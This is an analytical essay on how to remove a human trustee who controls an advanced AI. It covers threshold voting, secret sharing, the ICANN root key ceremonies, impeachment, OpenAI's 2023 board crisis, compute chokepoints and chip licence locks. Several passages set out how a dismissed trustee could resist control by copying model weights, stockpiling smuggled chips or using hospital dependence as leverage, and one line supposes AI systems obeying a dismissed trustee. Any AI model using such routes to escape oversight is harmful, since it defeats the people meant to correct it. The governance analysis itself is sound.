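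A caretaker could run the AI until the permanent successor takes over. It should be allowed to keep existing systems running and repair security flaws, but not to train or release a new model or change who holds the credentials. A captured body would then gain little by controlling the caretaker. These limits would delay the benefits to humanity, and the caretaker might be unable to respond if a rival developer released something dangerous. The appointment should also have a fixed end, since a caretaker can always find reasons to stay.

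Delaying a removal gives courts and the public time to object. Peru's Congress must normally wait at least three days between accepting a motion under the moral incapacity clause and voting on it, but four-fifths of its members can waive the wait. An attacker who controlled most of a removing body would use an exception like that. But a delay also gives a bad trustee time to copy the weights or destroy evidence. For AI, it would therefore be better to let a caretaker take over immediately and delay only the successor's appointment.

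Publishing the reasons for a removal makes a pretext easier to expose. In Poland's case, the government's memorandum on the bill became evidence against the government. But a body that expects a court to read its reasons will have lawyers write them, so the court should also be able to demand internal documents. Reasons also take time to write, and some evidence would have to stay secret, as it would for a panel of protectors.

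Peruvian legislator César Holguín has proposed a bill under which removing a president for moral incapacity could also end the terms of all 190 members of Congress and lead to a general election (La República, *César Holguín propone que vacancia presidencial por “incapacidad moral” también termine el*, 2026). A similar rule for AI would discourage a council from dismissing a trustee for selfish reasons, because its members would lose their own seats, but they might also keep a bad trustee to save those seats. The rule would do little to stop an attacker who needed the council only once, because the attacker's candidate would already control the AI by the time the members left office.

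## Does it help to require several independent bodies to agree?

If a single council can remove a trustee, an attacker only has to capture that council, which is fairly simple. Requiring several independent bodies to agree makes the attack harder, because the attacker has to capture more than one.

A threshold rule allows a removal only if at least k out of n bodies agree to it. If each body backs the removal with probability p, independently of the others, it succeeds with probability

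Σ (i = k to n) C(n, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ⁱ,

where C(n, i) again counts the ways to choose i of the n bodies. Suppose there are five bodies, and each would back a justified removal with probability 0.7. If three must agree, the removal succeeds with probability

10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.837.

The table gives the result for each threshold, and assumes that each body would also back an unjustified removal with probability 0.1.

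| Bodies that must agree | Chance of removing a bad trustee | Chance of removing a good trustee |
|---|---|---|
| One of five | 99.8% | 41% |
| Two of five | 96.9% | 8.1% |
| Three of five | 83.7% | 0.9% |
| Four of five | 52.8% | 0.05% |
| Five of five | 16.8% | 0.001% |

Requiring more bodies to agree protects both good and bad trustees, but the trade-off is much better for the first few increases than for the last. Raising the threshold from one body to three nearly eliminates wrongful removal while still allowing most bad trustees to be removed. Raising it from three to five prevents less than one more wrongful removal in a hundred attempts, and lets five out of six bad trustees stay.

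The best threshold depends on how much harm each kind of error does. If justified and unjustified attempts are equally common, requiring three of five bodies to agree is best when a wrongful removal does between about 2 and 38 times as much harm as a failure to remove. Above that range, four of five is better.

### When one event captures all five

These figures assume that the bodies make their mistakes independently, which is unlikely. Suppose that in 5% of cases a single outsider captures all five bodies and wants a good trustee gone. With a threshold of three, the chance of wrongful removal becomes

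0.05 + 0.95 × 0.0086 ≈ 5.8%.

With a threshold of five, the chance is still 5.0%. No threshold can lower it further, because captured bodies will all agree however many votes the rule requires. If the trustee captures them, there is the same 5% chance that even a fully justified removal fails.

Money can link bodies that are meant to be independent. A foundation that funds three of them can threaten all three budgets at once. Governments can also link them through appointments. A council, a court and a board of regulators may look separate even though the same two foreign ministries choose most of their members.

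For AI, shared information may be the most dangerous link between the bodies, because the trustee can exploit it without bribing or threatening anyone. If all five bodies rely on the trustee's own safety reports, one false report can mislead them all. They might also use the trustee's AI to analyse the evidence.

Adding more bodies of the same kind helps very little. If nine bodies vote instead of five, and five must agree instead of three, the 5% event still captures all of them, so the chance of wrongful removal falls only from 5.8% to 5.1%. Requiring consent from a sixth body that the event cannot capture, as well as from three of the original five, helps more. If the sixth body would back an unjustified removal with probability 0.1, the chance of wrongful removal falls to about 0.6%. But if it would back a justified removal with probability 0.7, the chance that a justified removal succeeds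 also falls, from 84% to about 59%.

An event that affects one body is less likely to affect a second body of a different kind. For example, governments can pressure a council of states, but they would need another method to influence a thousand people chosen by lot. The difference helps much less if both bodies get their facts from the same source.

An outsider can often control some of the bodies but not all. Suppose there are n bodies, and any one outsider could control at most m of them. The threshold, meaning the number of bodies that must agree to remove a trustee, should be higher than m, so that the outsider cannot remove a trustee alone, but no higher than n − m, so that the outsider cannot block a removal alone. With five bodies and m = 2, only a threshold of three works. With m = 3, no threshold works, and the bodies themselves have to change.

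### The internet's root key

A threshold rule has helped protect the internet's domain name system since 2010. The system converts names such as example.org into numerical addresses, and digital signatures let computers check that nobody has tampered with its answers. The chain of signatures starts with a single key, the root key signing key. ICANN, the non-profit that coordinates internet names, normally uses this key four times a year, in a "key ceremony" at one of two secure sites, in Virginia and California.

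Using the key requires three of seven officers, according to the *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) from IANA, the part of ICANN that looks after the key. The officers must come from separate organisations and have no affiliation with ICANN or with Verisign, a company that helps to run the system. If the equipment fails, five of seven other people can help to restore the key from a backup, and each of the seven must prove every year that they still have their share. The current officers, seven for each site, come from 13 countries, according to IANA's *Trusted Community Representatives*.

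Outsiders can check the work too. IANA's *Root KSK Ceremony 62* (2026) provides the script, computer logs and camera footage of the ceremony held that August.

Two failures in 2020 show how bodies that look independent can share a weakness. In February, the ceremony in California could not start because a safe's lock had malfunctioned, according to IANA's *Root Key Signing Key ceremony postponed* (2020). Technicians spent days opening it. Having seven officers on several continents did not help, because they all depended on the same safe.

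The pandemic also threatened to leave ICANN with fewer than three of its seven Virginia officers at its 41st ceremony, due there on 23 April 2020. Kim Davies, who was in charge of the ceremonies, wrote in *Contingency plans for the next Root KSK Ceremony* (2020) that some participants had withdrawn and others could not get flights. Only three of the seven officers lived in the United States, and one of those was unavailable that day. If ICANN invited all seven to every ceremony and each had an independent 10% chance of missing it, fewer than three would turn up about once in 5,700 ceremonies, or once in 1,400 years.

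If nobody used the key, the signatures would start to fail in July. ICANN's *Contingency Plans for Key Signing Key Ceremony* (2020) lists four options, from holding the ceremony as planned to suspending the signatures. ICANN chose the third, a ceremony run by a small team in California. Four officers sent their credentials to four surrogates in the Los Angeles area, according to Sarras's *Update on KSK Ceremony 41* (2020). ICANN's *Conducting a Key Signing Ceremony in the Face of COVID-19* explains that the surrogates were ICANN staff, that only seven people would be on site, and that they would produce nine months of signatures instead of three.

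The emergency plan kept the internet working, but it gave the credentials to the organisation they were supposed to restrain. Myasoedov (2020) replied to an early version of the plan on a public mailing list, warning that using credentials without their holders would "shatter confidence" in the model. ICANN admitted that trust might suffer, and tried to limit this with a live broadcast, an outside auditor and officers who watched remotely. The officers had also handed over their credentials voluntarily.

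An AI trustee would need an emergency procedure too, but that procedure should never give the missing votes to the trustee or to another removing body. The ceremonies are also an easier test than a dismissal, because the officers have to turn up and follow a script, and they rarely have a reason to disagree about whether the internet should keep working.

### How to split a secret

The five-of-seven backup uses secret sharing, a method that Shamir developed in *How to Share a Secret* (1979) for groups whose members do not trust each other. Shamir starts with a puzzle about eleven scientists who want to lock up their documents so that any six can open the cabinet, but no five can. They would need 462 ordinary locks, and each scientist would have to carry 252 keys.

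His solution turns the secret into a number and hides it in a curve. For a two-of-three rule, the curve is a straight line:

1. Let the secret be 7. Choose a random slope, say 4, which gives the line y = 7 + 4x.
2. Give the three people the heights of the line at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 11, 15 and 19.
3. Any two people can draw the line and read off its height at x = 0, which is 7.
4. One person alone cannot, because lines through a single point can have any height at x = 0.

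A threshold of three needs a parabola, and a threshold of k needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. The full method uses remainders after division by a large prime number, so k − 1 shares give no information about the secret.

If recovering the secret takes any three of five shares, the secret survives the loss of any two and stays hidden if any two are stolen. Issuing new shares from a new curve with the same secret also prevents a body that loses its place from combining its old share with the current ones.

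For an AI trustee, the secret could be a password needed to hand over control. The mathematics would then enforce the threshold without anyone having to obey a vote, but a bribed official's share would work as well as an honest official's. Whoever combines the shares could also keep the secret and act alone next time, so Shamir imagines a device that destroys its copy after each use.

### Why impeachment mostly removes judges

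American impeachment requires two bodies to agree. The House of Representatives brings charges by a simple majority, and the Senate can then remove the official by a two-thirds vote of the senators present. By early December 2026, the House had impeached 21 people, including Donald Trump twice. The results below come from the House's *List of Individuals Impeached by the House of Representatives*.

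| | Impeachments | Convicted | Acquitted | Resigned before a verdict | Charges dismissed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judges | 15 | 8 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| Everyone else | 7 | 0 | 5 | 0 | 2 |

The seven other cases involved three presidents (Trump twice), two cabinet secretaries and a senator, and none ended in a conviction. One likely reason is that the House and Senate are less independent than they look. The same two parties fill both, and a party loses far more when its president is removed than when a district judge is. A president is safe if 34 of the 100 senators stay loyal. The evidence against some of the judges was also unusually strong. Harry Claiborne, for example, had refused to resign after a criminal conviction.

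The record makes impeachment look somewhat weaker than it is, because it leaves out people who resigned before the House could vote, such as President Richard Nixon in 1974.

The latest attempt failed at the first stage. Thomas Massie, a Republican congressman, filed articles of impeachment against the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, partly over the war with Iran. On 10 November 2026, the House voted 211 to 204 to send them to a committee, which effectively killed them, according to NPR's *House votes to effectively end the impeachment effort against Pete Hegseth* (2026). Eleven Democrats were absent, according to BTPM's *Kennedy sees potential for second Hegseth impeachment attempt* (2026). If all eleven had voted with their party and nothing else had changed, the House would have rejected the referral by 215 to 211.

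Democrats will control both chambers from January, but Mother Jones' *Hegseth will probably be impeached next year* (2026) reports that they will have 56 senators. Convicting an impeached official takes 67 votes when every senator is present, so at least 11 Republicans would have to join them.

An impeached American official stays in office during the trial. President Andrew Johnson kept his powers for the three months between his impeachment in 1868 and his acquittal. Three months could be long enough for an AI trustee to train another model or destroy the evidence.

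### A design with two thresholds

A trust could separate the urgent decision to suspend a trustee from the permanent decision to remove them. A suspension can have a low threshold and happen quickly because it is fairly easy to reverse, while removal can require more agreement and take longer since it is much harder to undo.

Suppose the terms of Harbour's trust give votes to five bodies: a technical inspectorate, a panel of protectors, a board of charity regulators from several countries, a council of states with no vetoes, and an assembly of a thousand people chosen by lot. No government or donor may appoint or fund more than one of them. The procedure is as follows:

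1. Any two bodies can suspend the directors for thirty days. A caretaker named in advance runs the existing systems with Harbour's staff.
2. If three bodies vote for removal within the thirty days, the suspension continues for up to six months and the case goes to a tribunal.
3. The tribunal removes the directors if it finds one of the grounds listed in the trust's terms. Otherwise they return.
4. After a removal, a lottery picks the successors from a list that none of the five bodies controls.

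Assuming the earlier probabilities and no linked failures, the bodies would suspend 97% of bad trustees and 8% of good ones. If the tribunal then confirmed 90% of justified removals and 10% of unjustified ones, the procedure would remove about 75% of bad trustees and fewer than one in a thousand good ones.

### Harbour's directors hide a fault

Harbour's directors hid the nine-day monitoring fault for a year, until an engineer revealed it. If all five bodies had relied on the directors' reports, none would have noticed it in that time. An inspectorate with its own access to the monitoring records might have caught the fault within days.

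Suppose it did not, and the engineer brings it the logs. The inspectors check them against the directors' reports, and the protectors agree to a suspension the same afternoon. Both bodies are small and can meet at short notice, so nobody has to wait for a thousand citizens to convene. The caretaker takes over while the 600 staff keep the system running.

The council of states refuses to vote for removal because several of its members depend on Harbour's models. The regulators cast the third vote instead. Concealing a reportable safety failure is one of the listed grounds, so the tribunal dismisses the directors four months later. The directors lost control of the AI on the first day, although they may have destroyed some records before that.

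### A government wants its own candidate

Now suppose the directors have done nothing wrong, but a powerful government wants its own candidate to run Harbour. The government dominates the council of states. The rules forbid it from funding the protectors, so it secretly bribes most of them.

The government now has the votes of two bodies, which is enough to suspend the directors. But the caretaker cannot train a new model or give the government special access. The government cannot find a third vote, and the directors return after thirty days. Even with a third vote, it would have to persuade the tribunal that a listed ground existed, and even then the lottery would probably pick someone else.

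The government might try to wear the directors down by repeatedly trying to suspend them. If each unjustified attempt has an independent 8.1% chance of success, there is a 57% chance that at least one of ten attempts will succeed. The directors might prefer to give the government what it wants rather than face repeated attempts. A second attempt should therefore require new evidence, as it would before a tribunal.

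Requiring three bodies to agree to a suspension would stop this government altogether, but bad trustees would then avoid suspension 16% of the time instead of 3%. Waiting for a third body could also delay a suspension by days when hours matter. No voting rule can prevent the government from ignoring the procedure and sending in the police.

### When a body abstains, stalls or disappears

The votes on José Bustani showed that the way a body counts abstentions can decide the result. In the American Senate, a conviction takes two-thirds of the senators present. If 16 of the 100 senators stayed at home, 56 votes would be enough, because 56 is two-thirds of 84. But if those 16 came and refused to vote, 56 votes would be too few and the official would be acquitted. A simpler rule for five bodies is to require three votes for removal however many take part, so that an abstention always has the same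 effect as a vote against removal.

When several bodies must agree to remove a trustee, a body's silence helps the trustee, so each body should have to answer by a deadline and give its reasons. But a body may have a good reason not to decide yet. In December 2025, 47 Democrats voted "present" on a motion to shelve an impeachment of President Trump. Their leaders said that impeachment needed a full investigation first, according to The Independent's *House rejects second attempt to impeach Trump as Democrats vote ‘present’*. The trust could let three bodies extend a suspension once, for further investigation, without committing themselves to removal.

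If the bodies remain deadlocked, either the directors return or the caretaker stays. Letting the directors return favours a bad trustee, but keeping the caretaker would let an attacker win by stalling. The design above lets the directors return, which seems right when most of the bodies are not convinced. If two bodies still suspect the directors, inspectors could stay inside Harbour for a few months to monitor them.

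A body can also cease to exist. When the League of Nations did, South Africa argued that nobody had inherited the right to supervise it. If one of the five bodies disappears and removal still takes three votes, the chance that a justified removal gets enough votes falls from 84% to 65%. If two disappear, it falls to 34%. A trustee could therefore protect itself by getting bodies abolished or defunded.

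Lowering the threshold to two when only three bodies remain would restore the chance to 78%, but it would help an attacker who already controlled two of the three. It is safer to keep the threshold at three and fill the gap quickly. The root key has twelve backup representatives for this purpose. Dan Kaminsky, a security researcher who held one of the seven recovery shares, died in 2021, and David Lawrence replaced him in 2022. An institution is harder to replace than a person, so the trust's terms should name a substitute for each body while all five still exist.

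## What makes a removal take effect if the trustee refuses to go?

OpenAI's board had the legal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive, and it did so in November 2023. Five days later he was back, and three of the four directors who had voted to remove him were leaving the board. Altman was not strictly an AI trustee, because he worked for the non-profit's directors, who were supposed to control the technology for humanity. But he ran the company from day to day, and the directors could not get it to run without him.

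### The dismissal of Sam Altman

The board had six members: Altman, OpenAI's president Greg Brockman, its chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, and three outsiders, Helen Toner, Tasha McCauley and Adam D'Angelo. Sutskever had accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying" in a report for other directors, according to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman Day 9* (2026), which covers testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit. On 17 November, Sutskever and the three outsiders voted 4–0 to dismiss Altman. In its public statement, OpenAI (2023) gave little detail beyond a claim that he had not been "consistently candid" with the board, and named Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, as interim chief executive.

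Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, heard the news moments before the public did. By the next day its lawyers had drawn up papers for a new company to take in Altman and his colleagues (Luciano-Adams, 2026, *Microsoft CEO Testifies in Oakland Trial, Defends Partnership with OpenAI*). On Sunday the directors replaced Murati with Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming site Twitch. Microsoft then promised to hire Altman, Brockman and any colleagues who followed them.

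By the end of Monday, 747 of OpenAI's 770 employees (97%) had signed a letter threatening to join Microsoft unless the directors resigned and brought Altman back, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023). Fox Business' *OpenAI's employees revolt, threaten to quit unless board reinstates Altman and resigns* quotes the signatories as writing only that they "may choose to resign". Murati signed, as did Sutskever, who had voted to dismiss Altman three days earlier.

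The directors considered defying the threat. When OpenAI's chief strategy officer told them that letting the company die could not be their duty, one replied that its destruction could be consistent with the mission, as Fried and Reiter recount. But on Tuesday they agreed to rehire Altman, and Sutskever, Toner and McCauley left the board. Altman and Taylor announced in *Sam Altman returns as CEO, OpenAI has a new initial board* that Bret Taylor and Larry Summers would join D'Angelo on the board, and that Microsoft would have a non-voting observer.

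Taylor later testified that the outgoing directors had technically appointed the new ones, so even the reversal followed the rules. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, acknowledged in court that he had vetoed some proposed directors and approved others.

The new board hired a law firm, WilmerHale, to review Altman's dismissal. According to the summary OpenAI published, the firm concluded that the old directors had acted within their "broad discretion". This is fairly good evidence that the dismissal was lawful, because the new board had little reason to favor the directors it had replaced. The firm also found that Altman's conduct did not require his removal, and that the directors had not given him a chance to answer their concerns. It is therefore unclear whether his return corrected a wrongful removal or prevented a justified one from taking effect.

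### What the directors lacked

The directors controlled OpenAI's legal documents, but they depended on Microsoft for supercomputers and cloud services, and on the staff to operate them. Microsoft also had a licence to use OpenAI's technology, so employees who moved there could have resumed much of their work on the same kind of machines. Toner testified that Microsoft's offer "changed the calculus" and made the employees' threat to leave far more credible.

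Nadella once told an interviewer that Microsoft was "below them, above them and around them". When Musk's lawyer asked him about this at the trial, he said he had been talking about the technology, according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. But the technology alone is enough to explain his influence. If Microsoft had instead promised the directors not to hire any of the staff, the staff would have had a harder choice, although rival companies were already trying to recruit them.

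The directors also had no successor whom the staff would accept. They appointed two interim chief executives in three days, and the first signed the letter against the board. OpenAI had a capable leadership team, which Altman described on his return as "clearly ready to run the company without me", but its members were not willing to do so for that board.

The directors might have done better if they had agreed terms with Microsoft in advance, found a successor willing to stay, and prepared evidence to show the staff. But anyone they consulted could have warned Altman, which is a good reason for secrecy. A standing agreement with suppliers, made before anyone has a particular dismissal in mind, would avoid that problem.

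OpenAI's other stockholders now share the Foundation's power to remove the company's directors, though Fried and Reiter note that these stockholders can remove only a third of the directors in a year, and only with two-thirds of their own votes. Removing directors would not give the Foundation or the other stockholders any computers or engineers.

### What an AI trustee needs to keep running

South Africa stayed in Namibia for 23 years after its dismissal because it had an army there and could supply it. A trustee that refused to hand over advanced AI would also need supplies, and other people control most of them.

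| What the trustee needs | Who can withhold it | How fast | What would keep running |
|---|---|---|---|
| New chips | Chip designers, manufacturers, and governments that control exports | Months or years | Every chip already installed |
| Data centres | Their owners, or the police of the host state | Hours or days | Sites in other countries |
| Electricity | Utilities and grid operators | Seconds, or a day or two if there are backup generators | Sites with their own power plants |
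| Cloud accounts | The cloud company, or a government that gives it orders | Minutes or days | Computers the trustee owns |
| Staff | The staff themselves | Days | Automated systems, until something breaks |

Chip production is the most concentrated of these. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to the *AI Index Report 2026*, an annual survey from Stanford University's HAI institute. Nvidia, an American company that designs chips and has TSMC make them, accounts for over 60% of the world's AI computing power. A trustee that lost access to Nvidia's chips could not easily turn to China. *Geopolitics of AI*, from the research institute Epoch AI, estimates that the Chinese company Huawei will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026.

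Refusing to sell new chips hurts slowly, but it does hurt. Stanford HAI found that the world's AI computing power has grown 3.3 times a year since 2022. If that continued, a trustee with 20% of the total and no new chips would have

20% ÷ 3.3 ≈ 6%

after one year, and about 2% after two. It could still run everything it ran on the day of its dismissal, so the refusal would mainly prevent it from keeping up with other developers.

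Cutting off data centres and cloud accounts works much faster, and again a few organisations could do it. Five American companies, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle, owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI's *Hyperscalers control most compute*. Most of the machines are in America too. Epoch AI's *AI supercomputers performance share by country* gives the United States about three-quarters of the world's GPU cluster performance (GPU clusters are large groups of AI chips) and China 15%, as of May 2025. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, which uses data on who owns the chips, puts China's share at about 11%, measured by the electricity the chips use.

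A cloud company can cut off a customer quickly. In January 2021, after the attack on the US Capitol, Amazon gave the social network Parler roughly a day's notice that it would stop hosting it. Parler went offline and returned about five weeks later with another host. A developer of advanced AI would find it much harder to switch hosts, because few other companies have tens of thousands of suitable chips to spare.

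Governments can act through such companies, or people may believe that they do. In 2025, after the United States sanctioned Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court, the Associated Press reported that he had lost access to his Microsoft email account. Microsoft replied that it had never suspended its services to the court. In either case, an official who serves many countries was relying on an American company for his email.

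Staff may be the fastest check, as Altman's return to OpenAI showed, but they can protect a bad trustee as easily as a good one. They will also lose influence if AI systems do more of their work, and those systems might obey a dismissed trustee or a wrongful successor.

### Locks inside the chips

Engineers have proposed building controls into the chips themselves, so that nobody has to enter a building to switch them off. The simplest proposal only checks where a chip is:

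1. A computer at a known place sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and sends back the result.
3. The computer measures how long the reply took. No signal travels faster than light, so the chip can be no further away than

d = c × t ÷ 2,

where c is the speed of light and t is the time for the round trip. If the reply takes 10 milliseconds, the chip is within 1,500 kilometres. The test can show that a chip is still in roughly the right region, but not who is using it. A trustee that refuses to leave office has no need to move its chips, so location checks would do more to stop smuggling than to enforce a removal.

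An expiring licence would be more useful. The chip would run for a fixed period or amount of computation, then stop unless it received a new licence with a valid digital signature. If each licence lasted thirty days and the renewal dates were spread evenly, half of a dismissed trustee's chips would stop within fifteen days and the rest within thirty. Nobody would have to send a command, so the trustee could not keep the chips running by disconnecting them from the internet.

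A remote off switch would work at once, but only on chips that can receive the signal. Such switches already exist for other machines. In 2022, Russian troops took tractors and combine harvesters from a dealer in Ukraine to Chechnya, where they found that the machines had been locked remotely. ASML, the Dutch company whose machines are needed to make the most advanced chips, has reportedly told officials that it could disable its machines in Taiwan after an invasion.

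Among controls on AI chips, location checks are the closest to being used. In late 2025, Nvidia built optional software that lets customers estimate where their chips are. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in both houses of Congress in May 2025, would require such checks on advanced chips sent abroad, starting six months after it became law. It would therefore not affect a trustee whose computers were in Texas. Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, and elsewhere have published designs for expiring licences, but no major chipmaker appears to require such licences for its leading AI chips.

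Nvidia opposes remote off switches. It argued in August 2025, days after Chinese regulators questioned it about supposed back doors, that hackers would find and exploit any such switch. The objection is serious because one stolen key might let someone shut down much of the world's AI. The trustee could also try to tamper with the chips, since it would have physical possession of them and some of the world's best engineers to help.

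Whoever signs the licences could also dismiss a trustee without a vote. If Nvidia held the signing key, the body that removes trustees would need Nvidia's help to enforce its decision, and so would anyone who wanted to remove a good trustee.

### Threatening to sabotage the project

States that don't host the trustee have fewer peaceful options. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang discuss a violent one in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, a company that supplies training data. They wrote about rival states, not trustees, and their argument goes roughly as follows:

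1. A state that built superintelligence first might dominate its rivals or lose control of the system, and either would threaten the rivals' survival.
2. The rivals would therefore try to stop it before it succeeded.
3. Large AI projects are easy to damage, because they depend on data centres, power and cooling that an enemy can find.
4. If every state expects sabotage, none has much reason to race for dominance.

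They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think it already describes relations between the great powers. The sabotage could start with spying and secret interference in a training run, then escalate to open cyberattacks on power stations and, finally, missile strikes on data centres. They suggest that states keep this stable by making clear in advance how they would escalate and by building data centres far from cities.

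The same threat could put pressure on a country that sheltered a dismissed trustee, but critics doubt that it would deter reliably. Peter Wildeford, a forecaster who works on AI policy, points out that a rival may not be able to see how close a project is to success. A data centre training a dangerous model may look much like one serving customers, whereas a nuclear launch is hard to mistake. David Abecassis, who co-wrote the draft treaty on superintelligence, argues that deterrence needs clearer red lines than the proposal gives.

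Defenders can reply that the threat doesn't have to be certain. A government might hold back if it thought there was even a one-in-three chance of losing a $100 billion data centre. But the government making the threat has to believe that its target will not retaliate. Sabotage may also gain it little time. The Stuxnet computer worm, which most experts attribute to the United States and Israel, wrecked about a thousand of Iran's uranium centrifuges around 2009 and 2010, but Iran soon replaced them.

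Sabotage is an even worse way to remove a trustee than to stop a race. It destroys property held in trust for everyone and does not put anyone better in charge. It can also be used against good trustees, because a state that lost the vote could threaten the same data centres to get a trustee dismissed or make it obey.

### What a cut-off cannot reach

A trustee that expects dismissal can copy its model weights. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, which fits on a drive that a person can carry in a pocket. Over a connection of 10 gigabits per second, the copy would take

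8 × 10¹² bits ÷ 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds,

or about 13 minutes. One server with eight of Nvidia's H200 chips has just enough memory to hold such a model. Cutting off a trustee's data centres would therefore stop it from serving millions of people or training a successor model, but a small group could still use the old one. How much harm they could do depends on how dangerous a single copy is.

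Finding a computer for the copy would not be hard. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don’t use most AI compute* suggests that most of the world's AI computing power lies outside the leading laboratories, and much of it is for rent. Governments also lose track of chips. Epoch AI found trade data consistent with more than $3 billion of chips being smuggled into China through Malaysia, or about 100,000 chips at roughly $30,000 each. A trustee could stockpile chips the same way, though their electricity use would be harder to hide.

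Even a government that can switch everything off may not dare to. If hospitals in forty countries use Harbour's system to check drug doses, and Harbour's directors refuse to obey the tribunal that dismissed them, cutting the power would endanger patients that night, and the directors know it. The host could first stop the training of new models, which harms almost nobody, and keep the hospital service running under the caretaker. This works only if the two systems were built so that training can stop without stopping the hospital service. The trust's terms should require that separation, and regular drills in which hospitals work without the system for a day, because otherwise the directors become harder to remove with every new customer.

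### Is the host state the real removing body?

These facts suggest an objection to every arrangement that gives a court, a panel or an assembly the power of removal. Whoever can cut off the computing power decides whether the trustee goes, whatever the charter provides. For most leading developers today, that is the United States, where the data centres are. If the American government wants a dismissed trustee to stay, its police will not enforce the dismissal, and a vote by five independent bodies will have about as little effect as the General Assembly's vote on Namibia. The government may also be able to remove a trustee without any vote.

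The first half of the objection is strong. The procedure with five bodies and a tribunal removed about 75% of bad trustees under its assumptions. If the host carried out only 60% of those decisions, the trustee would actually leave in

0.75 × 0.6 = 45%

of cases. The figure would probably be lower for the trustees that matter most, because a host has more to gain from a bad trustee that favours it than from one that is merely careless.

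The second half treats the host state as if it had a single will, which it usually doesn't. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills to prevent a strike. The Supreme Court ruled in June that he had no power to do this without Congress, and he gave them back. Truman had far more physical force than the steel companies or the judges, but he needed officials to carry out his orders, and they accepted that the court could decide which orders were lawful. For the same reason, Peru's police arrested Pedro Castillo, who had been president that morning, after he tried to shut down Congress.

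Legal authority can therefore be enough to remove a trustee who refuses to go, as long as the people with physical control recognise it. It fails when they don't, as with OpenAI's staff, or when they answer to a government that ignores the ruling.

### Binding the host in advance

The best reply to the objection is that a host can commit its power to someone else's decision before a dispute starts. For Harbour, the commitment might have four parts:

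1. The host passes a law that makes the tribunal's order enforceable as if its own highest court had made it.
2. Harbour's cloud company signs a contract to transfer the accounts to the caretaker when it receives the order.
3. The five removing bodies each hold a share of the key that signs the chips' licences. Any three must agree to renew, so three refusals stop the chips.
4. A fund outside the directors' control pays the staff who stay to work for the caretaker.

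This would have solved much of the problem at OpenAI, because Microsoft would already have promised to support whoever lawfully took over. The third part works even if the host does nothing, but if war or a pandemic prevented three bodies from signing, the chips would stop although nobody wanted them to. Licences for essential services should therefore last longer than those for training.

The host and the company might not keep their promises. In a 1947 agreement, the United States made a similar promise to the United Nations, that it would not obstruct people travelling to the UN's headquarters in New York on UN business. It has usually kept this promise, even for officials of governments it dislikes. But in 1988 it refused a visa to Yasser Arafat, the Palestinian leader, and the General Assembly moved its debate to Geneva to hear him. In 2025 it refused one to Mahmoud Abbas, who spoke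 by video instead. A host would be tempted to make a similar exception when an AI trustee is dismissed, and a data centre could not be moved to another country at short notice, as the debate was.

A more encouraging dispute, also from 1988, began when the Justice Department sued to close the Palestinian observer mission at the UN under a law Congress had passed. A federal judge in New York ruled that the law did not override the 1947 agreement. The government did not appeal, and the mission stayed open. A host's promise seems more reliable when its own judges can enforce it. But Congress could have overridden the agreement with a clearer law, and a legislature could do the same to protect an AI trustee from removal.

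A cloud company with a contract to obey a tribunal would probably honour it in most cases, but break it if its own government threatened something worse than a lawsuit. SWIFT, a Belgian cooperative that carries payment messages between the world's banks, has faced conflicting pressure of this kind. In March 2012 it cut off Iranian banks within days of an EU decision that required it to. By November 2018 the EU wanted to keep trading with Iran, but SWIFT suspended several Iranian banks after American officials warned that it could face sanctions. SWIFT said it was acting to protect the stability of the financial system.

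Spreading the computers over several countries would make any one broken promise less serious. Suppose each host has a 0.7 probability of keeping its promise. If all of Harbour's computers are in one country, a dismissed board has a 30% chance of keeping them all. If they are divided equally among four countries that decide independently, that chance falls to 0.3⁴, or about 0.8%. But the chance that the board loses them all also falls, from 70% to 0.7⁴, or about 24%. In most of the remaining cases, the board would have a quarter or half of the computers and a friendly government. That is too little to lead the world in AI for long, but more than enough to run the model it already has.
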